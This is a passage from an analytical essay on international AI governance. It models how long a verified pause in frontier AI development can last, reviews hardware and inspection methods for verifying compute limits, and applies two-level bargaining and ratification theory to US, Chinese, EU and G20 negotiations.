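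| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The two limits are equal when 0.383/w = 0.0556, which gives a window of 6.89 months. The window reaches that length in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The capability gap is the same as on the first day, so a government that tracked only its lead would have no warning.

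The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after a violation comes to light | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
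| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

At half the cost, the agreement in effect covers the whole 36-month pause in the example, because after month 31.8 too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research also helps, cutting the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third in Gan's simulation. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The countries also have to verify the research, which could use up some of this gain.

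The last row suggests that closely matched rivals would struggle to reach an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement would need 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between such rivals barely possible.

Growth in computing power drives the clock, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would stop it, at least in this model. Freezing the stock would be a much larger sacrifice, because companies also use those chips to serve paying customers.

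More fear of catastrophe does not always help either. It made a joint pause easier to sustain in the race model by Roussel and colleagues, but here it can also destroy the threat of racing that deters cheating. If the risk in a race were 60% instead of 40%, racing would be worth 0.4 and waiting 0.6. A country that caught its rival cheating would then prefer to keep waiting, so the rival could cheat without fear of a response. With the much higher racing risks in Gan's own simulation, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

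The most questionable assumption is probably that falling behind temporarily is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only being first to build such AI matters, the follower gains little by cheating and the agreement is much safer than the table suggests. The table is closer to the truth if a country could use a temporary lead to attack its rival's data centres.

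### What inspectors learn by accident

The only drawback of monitoring in this model is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the budget for inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and that the larger problem is that inspectors learn about more than compliance. Inspection has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned to attack or build more weapons. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

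One case is the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s that limited battleships. Shipyards built battleships in the open and took years to finish them, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military models. France would not accept limits on air and land forces without inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that its safety depended on keeping the shortage secret.

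After the Gulf War, inspectors checking Iraq for banned weapons had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed those visits even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing sensitive details. In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor at one missile plant, which showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

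Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always give the need for secrecy as its reason. But the documents Coe and Vaynman cite include internal assessments, such as a 1932 British Admiralty memorandum, which are better evidence of motive than public statements.

Satellites can see a large AI data centre but not how its chips are used, and the same chips can run a hospital's software, plan a military operation or train a forbidden model. An inspector who checks what the chips are doing may also see military work or the parameters of an unreleased model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes from this that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that controls on developing superintelligence might work even if the trade-off between transparency and security is far from ideal.

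The risk of exposure affects how to interpret the price of 27 in the earlier example. At that price, even minimal monitoring uses up 57% of each country's gain from the pause, which seems far too much for inspectors' salaries and equipment. If countries had only those expenses, the agreement could probably last much longer. If each country also lost secrets worth as much to it as it paid for monitoring, the effective price would double, and no agreement would be possible from the start. Simply adding exposure to the price also understates the danger, since in Coe and Vaynman's version exposure can tempt the inspecting country to attack.

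A neutral inspectorate could help, provided that neither side can infiltrate it. In Iraq, the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams.

### Checks built into the hardware

Engineers have proposed an equivalent of the missile-plant sensor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through this processor, which can sign a statement about what the chip has done, for example that it took part in no training run above an agreed size. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it needs for signing, and designers could make it destroy the AI chip as well. The inspecting country would learn whether its rival had kept the rule, without seeing the rival's data.

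Nobody has yet shown that such a system works between hostile states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, there is still no working prototype of a counter inside the chip that measures how much computation the chip has done. Chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop one, and about 4 more years to get it into enough of the world's chips. An agreement signed now would have to rely on people, cameras and power meters for roughly its first six to eight years. In the baseline example, cooperation fails in less than two years.

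Some cruder methods already exist. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but Ansari points out that researchers have tested it on operators who cooperate, not on those who disguise the work. No published study measures how often power monitoring alone would raise a false alarm. False alarms matter because the pause model assumes that every finding is true. A mistaken finding could restart the race, which would be much worse than wrongly fining a developer.

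The countries would also have to trust the device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that existing commercial security chips would not be secure enough, and that a suspicious government would look for hidden weaknesses in any design from its rival. The two sides could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Duplication might raise the extra cost from around 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which seems cheap if it means neither country has to trust the other's processor.

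Inspectors would need to monitor factories too. If they took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. The enclosure is probably the weakest part, because engineers can check much of a processor's logic mathematically but have no comparable method for a physical seal. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

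*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a different approach, in which inspectors verify the data entering and leaving a whole cluster of chips. Neither side would then have to trust a processor made by the other. This would remove the hardest negotiation over design, but inspectors would still need to know where every cluster is.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

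Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and find that most concentrate on monitoring declared data centres. They treat tracking newly made chips and finding existing chips that a country has hidden as separate tasks, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

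That search would be hard. The research group Epoch AI, working mostly from public documents and satellite images, has located data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which leaves about 4.5 million. The owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, are unknown. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments with spies and legal powers could do much better. But satellites reliably detect only facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A smaller facility looks like an ordinary building and employs fewer people who might report it.

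Better training methods would make this problem worse over time. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips each year, a violation fits into a smaller building and costs more to find, but Gan holds that cost constant. The real window for cooperation could therefore close before month 18.9, even if everything else in the example were right.

Some rules also require inspectors to monitor a much larger share of chips than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on using existing models to do forbidden research. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors could be confident that such a ban was being followed only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. With a limit on very large training runs, inspectors can miss some chips, as long as nobody can gather enough of those chips in one programme to exceed the limit.

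### Why a lasting deal can be harder to reach

Even with good monitoring, governments have to choose among the agreements they could enforce. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models bargaining and enforcement as two linked stages. Two states each hold out for their preferred version of a deal until one gives in and accepts the version it likes less. They then carry out the deal, and each can cheat for a while before the other notices.

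Suppose the better version is worth 1 a year to whichever side gets it and the worse version is worth zero, while having no deal costs each side 5 a year. Both discount the future by 10% a year, so getting the better version forever is worth 10 today. Holding out for a year costs 5, which is worthwhile for either side only if the other has about a 50% yearly chance of giving in. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, one of them gives in after a year on average, and they have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year.

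If they discount the future by only 5%, the better version is worth 20, so both hold out longer. The average wait doubles to two years, and the chance of agreeing within the first year falls to 39%.

The same patience that makes a deal harder for governments to reach makes it easier to enforce. Suppose cheating yields 10 a year until the other side notices, and the deal then collapses for good. At a 10% discount rate, the side with the worse version of the deal will comply as long as detection takes less than about four years. At 5%, it will comply as long as detection takes less than about eight.

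The length of the deal has a similar effect. If its benefits would end after two years, the better version could be worth no more than 2, and neither side would accept losing 5 a year for long to win it. Each side would have much more reason to hold out for better terms in a permanent pause in AI development than in a short one, since a permanent pause might fix which country leads for decades.

Fearon's model allows only two versions of the deal. When states can compromise between them and know each other's preferences, theory usually predicts immediate agreement, as in Rubinstein's model. When preferences are hidden, long standoffs are possible again, but theorists disagree about when to expect them. Fearon's result is a reason to be cautious about long agreements, but it does not predict that they will be delayed.

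States that expect no version of an agreement to be enforceable in the second stage have no reason to bargain seriously in the first, and may instead sign something vague or discuss how monitoring could work. A lack of hard bargaining over a pause may therefore mean that governments doubt that it could be monitored, rather than that they see no value in it.

### How an agreement should end

Governments can shorten an agreement by specifying when it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train any one model, which the parties would raise as development became safer. None of the arms and environmental treaties Finke surveys specifies a goal that would end the treaty once it was met. Their terms for ending mostly cover members that want to leave early.

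A fixed date is the easiest condition for ending a limit to verify, but it does not depend on whether the danger has passed, and developers that expect the limit to lapse will prepare to speed up as soon as it does. Another option is to relax the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could then cause an incident, and a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Progress in safety research is the condition most closely tied to whether the danger has passed, but it is harder to measure, and a government may not let a council of experts decide for it.

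Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In the meantime, a country could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

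The four-month notice period is based on the worry that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest gigawatt-scale site anyone has planned would take 12 months, but one company has already completed a frontier data centre in about four. If the notice period were longer, members could still be waiting for it to end when the outsider switched on its machines. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

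Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, because such clauses have caused trouble. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept that it has left.

Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*. Unlike a pause, a cap on training runs lets some progress continue, but the comparison still suggests a shorter first term. A firm end date protects an agreement in its last months. In a 24-month pause, a follower that began to cheat in month 18 would need 7.1 months to catch up but have only six. On the baseline numbers, a pause of up to about 26 months would never enter the period in which cooperation fails, while a 36-month pause would enter it in month 18.9. This estimate is rough because the model leaves out the value of a secret head start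 too small to overtake the leader.

The protection works only if both countries expect the pause to end on time. If they expect to renew it, a country that cheats in month 18 has as much time as it needs. Renewal also does not restore the original window, because the chips installed during the first term are still there. A second term that began in month 24 would start with a window of 5.74 months, which is too short at the original cost of monitoring. The parties would need cheaper inspections by then, or a limit on new chips, and it would be sensible to make renewal conditional on having one of these.

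The treaty should also let members suspend their obligations immediately after a proven violation, and require notice only for other withdrawals. If a country that caught its rival cheating had to give four months' notice before restarting, the delay would cause cooperation in the baseline example to fail in about month 4.

Late in a long pause, a member could even use the notice period to hide a breakout. By about month 33, the follower in the example could catch up with the leader in four months. If it secretly restarted development on the day it gave notice, and the leader stayed paused until the notice period ended, the follower could catch up before it was legally allowed to restart. To prevent this, the other members would need the right to resume development as soon as anyone gave notice.

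## How does the need for approval at home change the outcome?

Inspectors can deter a government from cheating, but they cannot make its legislature carry out an agreement the government has signed. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing some imports that raised the tariffs on them, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this involuntary defection, since the negotiator cannot deliver what he promised. In voluntary defection, which the compliance condition is meant to prevent, a party could keep its promise but gains more by breaking it. Partners may struggle to tell the two apart, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

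### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam describes international talks as a two-level game. Each leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and political advisers. An agreement has to lie in every party's win-set, the set of agreements that its constituents at home would approve.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval an agreement needs at home, whether or not anyone votes. For example, ratification fails if a debtor country's trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that the government agreed with the International Monetary Fund. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

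Legislators can normally only accept or reject a deal, because any amendment reopens the international talks. They therefore compare it with having no deal, even if they can imagine a better one. Those who lose little without an agreement are the hardest to satisfy, so Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them.

Politics at home can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices by the end of 1980. Each promise already had supporters inside the government that made it, but those supporters were too weak to win on their own. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and let the other leaders push him into it. Some Americans who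 opposed higher oil prices would accept them in return for more export jobs, and only a deal with foreign governments could offer that exchange. The governments carried out almost everything they had promised.

A limit on American AI developers might gain votes in the same way if it came with an equal limit on Chinese developers, which Congress cannot impose by itself.

Disagreement at home can widen the range of possible deals. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept only a standard on testing, another 45% only a standard on reporting, and the remaining 10% either one. Each standard could then pass with 55% of the vote. If instead 90% would accept only the testing standard, the reporting standard could not pass, and the negotiator would have only one option.

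### When tied hands help

In the stringency example, the developer gained 6 − s from a standard of stringency s, the government gained s − 2, and they settled at 4. Suppose the legislature must also approve the standard and will reject anything too lax. Like the court that ruled out strict standards, this requirement removes some options without changing what either side gets if the talks fail.

| Lowest stringency the legislature accepts | Zone of agreement | Nash's solution | Government's gain | Developer's gain |
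|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 to 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 to 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 to 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 6.5 | Empty | No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If the legislature's minimum is 3, nothing changes, because the parties would have chosen a stricter standard anyway. A minimum of 4.5 forces the developer to concede half a point, and the government does better than if it had not needed approval. At a minimum of 6.5, no standard is acceptable to both the legislature and the developer.

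Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make a concession does not have to make it, though he warned that the other side may be unable to concede enough either. Political scientists call this idea the Schelling conjecture. In the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State used the tactic by repeatedly warning the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about constraints at home "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

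The exact figure of 4.5 depends partly on Nash's formula, under which the developer concedes only what the legislature demands. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the parties would settle at about 4.9. In *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, Butler (2004) criticises an earlier model of ratification on similar grounds, arguing that we should expect negotiators to compromise in ways that Nash's solution rules out when payoffs are linear, as they are here.

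### Where the conjecture breaks down

The model that Butler criticises comes from Milner and Rosendorff's *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997). They find that, without elections, an executive can win concessions by pointing to a hawkish legislature only if the legislature is not too hawkish, which is the difference between the third and last rows of the table. They then add an election, which leaves the executive unsure of the legislature's preferences. As the executive and legislature move further apart, ratification fails more often and the executive loses influence over the foreign country.

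The effect of needing domestic approval depends on who is uncertain about what the legislature will accept. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) finds that if only the foreign side is uncertain, the constraint may or may not bring better terms, but it does not make ratification difficult, because a negotiator who knows the legislature's limit has no reason to bring home a deal that will fail. If negotiators are unsure about their own legislature, ratification can fail, although they may still do better on average than without the constraint.

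The stringency example can produce this second result. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the legislature will accept 4.5 and a 5% chance that it will insist on 5. The parties could avoid any risk of rejection by agreeing on 5, but Nash's solution is to sign at 4.5 despite the 5% risk. The government's expected gain is then 2.4, which is still more than the 2 it would get with no legislature to satisfy.

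The other side's doubts can be more damaging. Suppose the legislature really will reject anything below 4.5, but the developer thinks there is an even chance that the government is bluffing. The developer can concede at once and gain 1.5, or hold out for 4. If the government is bluffing, it gives in and the developer gains 2. If it is not, the developer concedes after a delay that has reduced both sides' gains by a quarter. Holding out gains the developer 1.56 on average, more than the 1.5 from conceding at once, so it holds out. Because the constraint is real, the government gains 1.9 and the developer 1.1, and both would have done better if the legislature had no say.

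Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, proves that such costly delays can occur when both negotiators face constraints and information is incomplete. In some cases the result is the opposite of what Schelling's conjecture predicts. When information is complete, a negotiator with a severe constraint still gets better terms than one with a mild or moderate constraint. If both constraints are severe, there may be no deal that both sides would approve. In the example, a company board that rejected anything above 4 would rule out agreement with a legislature that demanded 4.5, even though the negotiators would have settled at 4 without these constraints.

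In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys defends the conjecture that the need for ratification helps a negotiator, which some of this work disputes. Most earlier models assume that the legislature approves any deal that is better than no agreement. A real legislature can reject such a deal because it expects the negotiators to return with a better one. Once Humphreys allows for this, the conjecture holds in a wide range of cases, as long as having no agreement would hurt everyone. The exceptions are cases in which the negotiators are very impatient and there is little room to divide the benefits.

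A government in AI talks would gain most from a domestic limit on what it can agree to that is moderately strict and easy for outsiders to verify, such as a published law. A vague warning about unhappy legislators is much weaker, because every government can give one.

### Signing when approval is weak

Weak ratification is approval at home that is uncertain, reversible or absent. It matters because signing an agreement usually requires some sacrifice before anyone knows whether the agreement will take effect. A government may have to use up political support or reveal how it tests models, and a developer may have to postpone a training run.

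Let q be the chance that it does, g the party's gain if it does, and k the upfront cost, which the party bears either way. Signing is worth qg − k on average and refusing is worth zero, so the party signs if

qg > k, or q > k/g.

With a gain of 2 and a cost of 0.5, q must be above 0.25. If the cost is 0.02, any chance above 1% is enough. When the cost is this low, a government can sign a promise it expects to fail, so its signature is weak evidence of what it thinks will happen.

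A low q also favours shallow terms. Suppose the gain is proportional to the agreement's depth d, and the upfront cost rises with the square of depth. With the original deal at d = 1, signing is worth 2qd − 0.5d², which is highest when d = 2q. If q is 0.25, the party does best with an agreement half as deep as the original. That agreement is worth 0.125 to the party, while the original is worth nothing.

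Uncertainty gives parties a reason to wait as well. Suppose the probability of approval, q, is 0.4, and an election next year will settle whether approval is certain or impossible. Signing now is worth 0.3. A party that waits and signs only if approval is certain expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, or 0.54 if it values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, so it will wait even though signing now would be worthwhile. If the danger from AI is growing in the meantime, other people may suffer much of the harm from the delay.

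A leader who needs no approval can sign immediately, but the partner then has less reason to rely on the signature. Suppose an agreement is worth 0.5 a year to the partner, which must first spend 1.2 on new inspection equipment. Over four years the partner gains 2, so the spending is worthwhile. If the next leader cancels the agreement after two years, the partner gains only 1, which is less than it spent. A partner that expects this will sign but put off buying the equipment.

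Negotiators can reduce the problem by making expensive duties start only after every party has ratified, which lowers k. They can also try to raise q beforehand. After the failure over the American Selling Price, Congress passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed future trade deals a vote without amendments. The law also set up committees through which industry could influence the talks as they happened. But in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida, 1996), polling constituents before the talks can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint on the negotiator.

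### The United States

An American president can join an international agreement in several ways, and the easiest to complete are also the easiest to undo.

| Route | Approval needed | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | By withdrawing, usually with the notice the treaty requires |
| Agreement backed by an act of Congress | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By withdrawing, though the laws that carry it out stay until Congress repeals them |
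| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | No vote in Congress | By the president's own decision |

The Paris climate agreement shows how little other countries can rely on a US commitment made without Senate approval. Barack Obama joined it that way in 2016, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Senate approval offers limited protection. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it thirty years earlier. Exit clauses set how much notice a president must give, and presidents have not asked the Senate for permission to use them.

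From January 2027 the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks a bill on AI could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs, because many Republicans also want safety rules. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill, and overriding him would take the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects an override to be very hard at today's level of concern.

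A treaty needs a president willing to negotiate it and, if every senator is present, 67 votes in the Senate, so 11 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. In the trade models, the legislature is typically more hostile to a deal than the executive, which lets the executive ask other countries for more concessions. But on AI rules, most of the new Congress may well want a stricter standard than the president does. Trump could hardly cite that majority as a reason to offer a laxer standard, though he could point to the 34 senators who can block a treaty.

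Congress could still change the bargaining with China. Wiblin suggests that it might restore and strengthen controls on chip exports, which he thinks would give the United States a stronger position if it ever sought an AI treaty. This is plausible because stronger controls would worsen China's disagreement point, giving it more to gain from a deal. But if Congress barred the president from relaxing the controls, the president could not offer chips in return for a stricter standard. Congress could avoid this by letting the president relax the controls under an agreement that met conditions set in the law.

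### China and the European Union

Ratification does not require an elected legislature. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties and important agreements. The committee is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leaders want, so the decisive approval comes earlier, when the leadership settles its position with the ministries, the military and the security services.

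If Xi Jinping personally endorses a standard, q is probably high for China. A Chinese negotiator therefore gains less from claiming that others at home might reject a deal, because foreigners will doubt that anyone in Beijing could refuse. Foreigners also cannot easily see disagreements inside the party, and the leaders who approve an agreement can abandon it without losing a public vote. Even so, formal ratification is not automatic. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 but has never ratified it. The United States signed it the same year, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

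The European Union's constraints are more visible. The European Commission usually negotiates on instructions from the national governments, which then have to approve the result in the Council. The European Parliament must consent to most major agreements, and in 2012 it rejected one on counterfeiting that the EU and most of its member states had already signed. If an agreement also covers powers that belong to the member states, each of them has to ratify it. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up a trade deal with Canada this way.

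These hurdles may give the EU some of the advantage that Schelling described. Sophie Meunier and co-authors studied trade talks between the EU and the United States and attributed the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its institutions give its negotiators. The EU also has a published law on AI, so a Commission negotiator can truthfully tell Washington that the EU cannot accept weaker duties than those in the AI Act unless its own legislators amend it. The negotiator would find it harder to promise quick approval of anything involving national security, where member states guard their authority.

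### Companies as signatories and as a lobby

A chief executive can usually sign a voluntary text such as the White House Accord without asking shareholders, but still needs the board's support. The board in turn needs the support of staff and investors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The company reinstated him within days. A safety standard that caused a similar revolt would fail at home in Putnam's sense, even if the board had approved it.

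Approval is simpler when one person controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, but that person can reverse the approval alone. A company about to sell shares has a different problem, because its future investors have not agreed to anything. It could reduce their uncertainty by describing the standard and its likely effect on profits before they buy.

Companies sometimes avoid signing even principles they helped to write. An article on the website Freedom Bunker reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others helped draft ten principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace. The article cites the BBC as saying that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed them.

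When governments negotiate, developers influence what their government can get approved. Putnam expects groups that bear concentrated costs to have special influence over ratification, and few groups would bear more of the cost of an AI standard than the companies it restricts. Suppose the side that gains 6 − s is now the government of a country with several frontier developers. If the developers persuade its legislature to reject anything above 3, the zone shrinks to between 2 and 3, and Nash's solution falls from 4 to 3. If they lower the limit below 2, there is no agreement.

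The two-thirds rule makes it easier to block a treaty in the United States, because opponents need only 34 senators. In the next Senate, all 34 could come from the 44 members who are not Democrats.

Developers lobby both for and against regulation, however. At a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman supported the Trump administration's call for light regulation, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Dario Amodei has since proposed laws that would require audits and include measures to manage the pace of development. When a leading developer asks for a rule, a senator who fears damaging the industry has less reason to vote against it. Such support might enlarge the American win-set, particularly if the rule also bound foreign competitors.

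### The Manchester summit

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms. The compact would have four principles: humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. G20 leaders are due to meet on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

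Downing Street has not announced the compact's legal form or a procedure for approving it. The Freedom Bunker article says leaders would "ratify" the deal in Manchester, but this is probably loose wording, because the G20 has no founding treaty and cannot make law for its members. An endorsement by its leaders would be an agreement at the international level, which would still need approval at home.

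ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham cited a precedent at the United Nations in September. He recalled that during the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups had settled principles that each country then put into practice. For the compact, the equivalent of ratification would be the laws, budgets and instructions to regulators that followed the summit.

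Countries would differ in how much of the compact they carried out. Xi's endorsement might come close to informal approval in China. Trump could order federal agencies to carry out parts of the compact, but the next president will take office less than 14 months after the summit and could cancel those orders. The EU could implement much of the compact through its existing AI Act.

The signing rule suggests that a mild text would attract nearly everyone. At the North Carolina meeting, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". Under these non-binding principles, governments should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, so most governments could sign without changing anything. Leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at their summit in Florida in December 2026. Before the North Carolina meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will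 ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Washington would press for this restriction.

The Carolina Principles could hinder Burnham's plan for independent checks, since somebody has to carry out the checks. Britain could rely on existing bodies, such as its AI Security Institute, or on private auditors. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a similar plan in two steps. Britain would first seek technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and only then a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The first step takes little to start and needs little approval. Weak ratification would matter most in the second step.

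The G20 can adopt a text without the United States. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, many major economies backed a G20 leaders' declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 that Washington declined to join. But an AI safety agreement without the United States would exclude the home country of most leading developers, and so lose much of the coverage that makes membership worthwhile. Britain also has its own reasons to avoid a confrontation. The Armenian report *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (mitk.am, 2026) cites a person familiar with British government thinking, who said the government feared that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House. The report also says Washington had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until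 American testers had cleared them.

Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit to act. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek the international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI legislation. This leaves Burnham freer to negotiate, which might help in finding a text that everyone can sign. However, he will have no British law to point to when another government asks for weaker terms, and his partners will have to guess what Parliament would pass.

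## How well do bargaining models predict what is agreed?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of what the G20 will agree in Manchester, but political scientists have tested bargaining models on past negotiations. Their largest test used European Union legislation. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006) sums up the results. It is the closing chapter of *The European Union Decides*, edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König.

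### 162 disputes in Brussels

The researchers chose 66 proposals for EU laws that the Council of Ministers discussed in 1999 and 2000, including one on health warnings on tobacco. They interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly Brussels officials who had watched the negotiations from inside. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) describes the scoring. The experts divided the proposals into 162 disputed issues. For each issue, an expert put the two most extreme parties at 0 and 100 and placed the other governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament on the same scale. The expert also scored how much the issue mattered to each party, and recorded the final outcome and what would have happened without an agreement.

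Each model used these scores to make a forecast between 0 and 100, and its error was the distance between that forecast and the real outcome. Achen (2006), in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, opens the comparison with a warning about confident forecasts, citing the economist Irving Fisher's claim in October 1929, just before the crash, that stocks had reached "a permanently high plateau".

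The most accurate model in the book predicted outcomes by averaging governments' positions, weighted by each government's power and how much the issue mattered to it. Suppose three governments disagree about how often inspectors should visit a factory, and their positions are scored 0, 60 and 100. The first has twice the voting power of each of the others, and the issue matters twice as much to the second as to either of the others. Multiplying power by importance gives weights of 2, 2 and 1, so the forecast is (2 × 0 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 100)/5, or 44. Models based only on the EU's formal rules, such as who may propose a law and who may block it, were the least accurate. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, found that bargaining models remain more accurate than these procedural models when the experts' scores contain mistakes.

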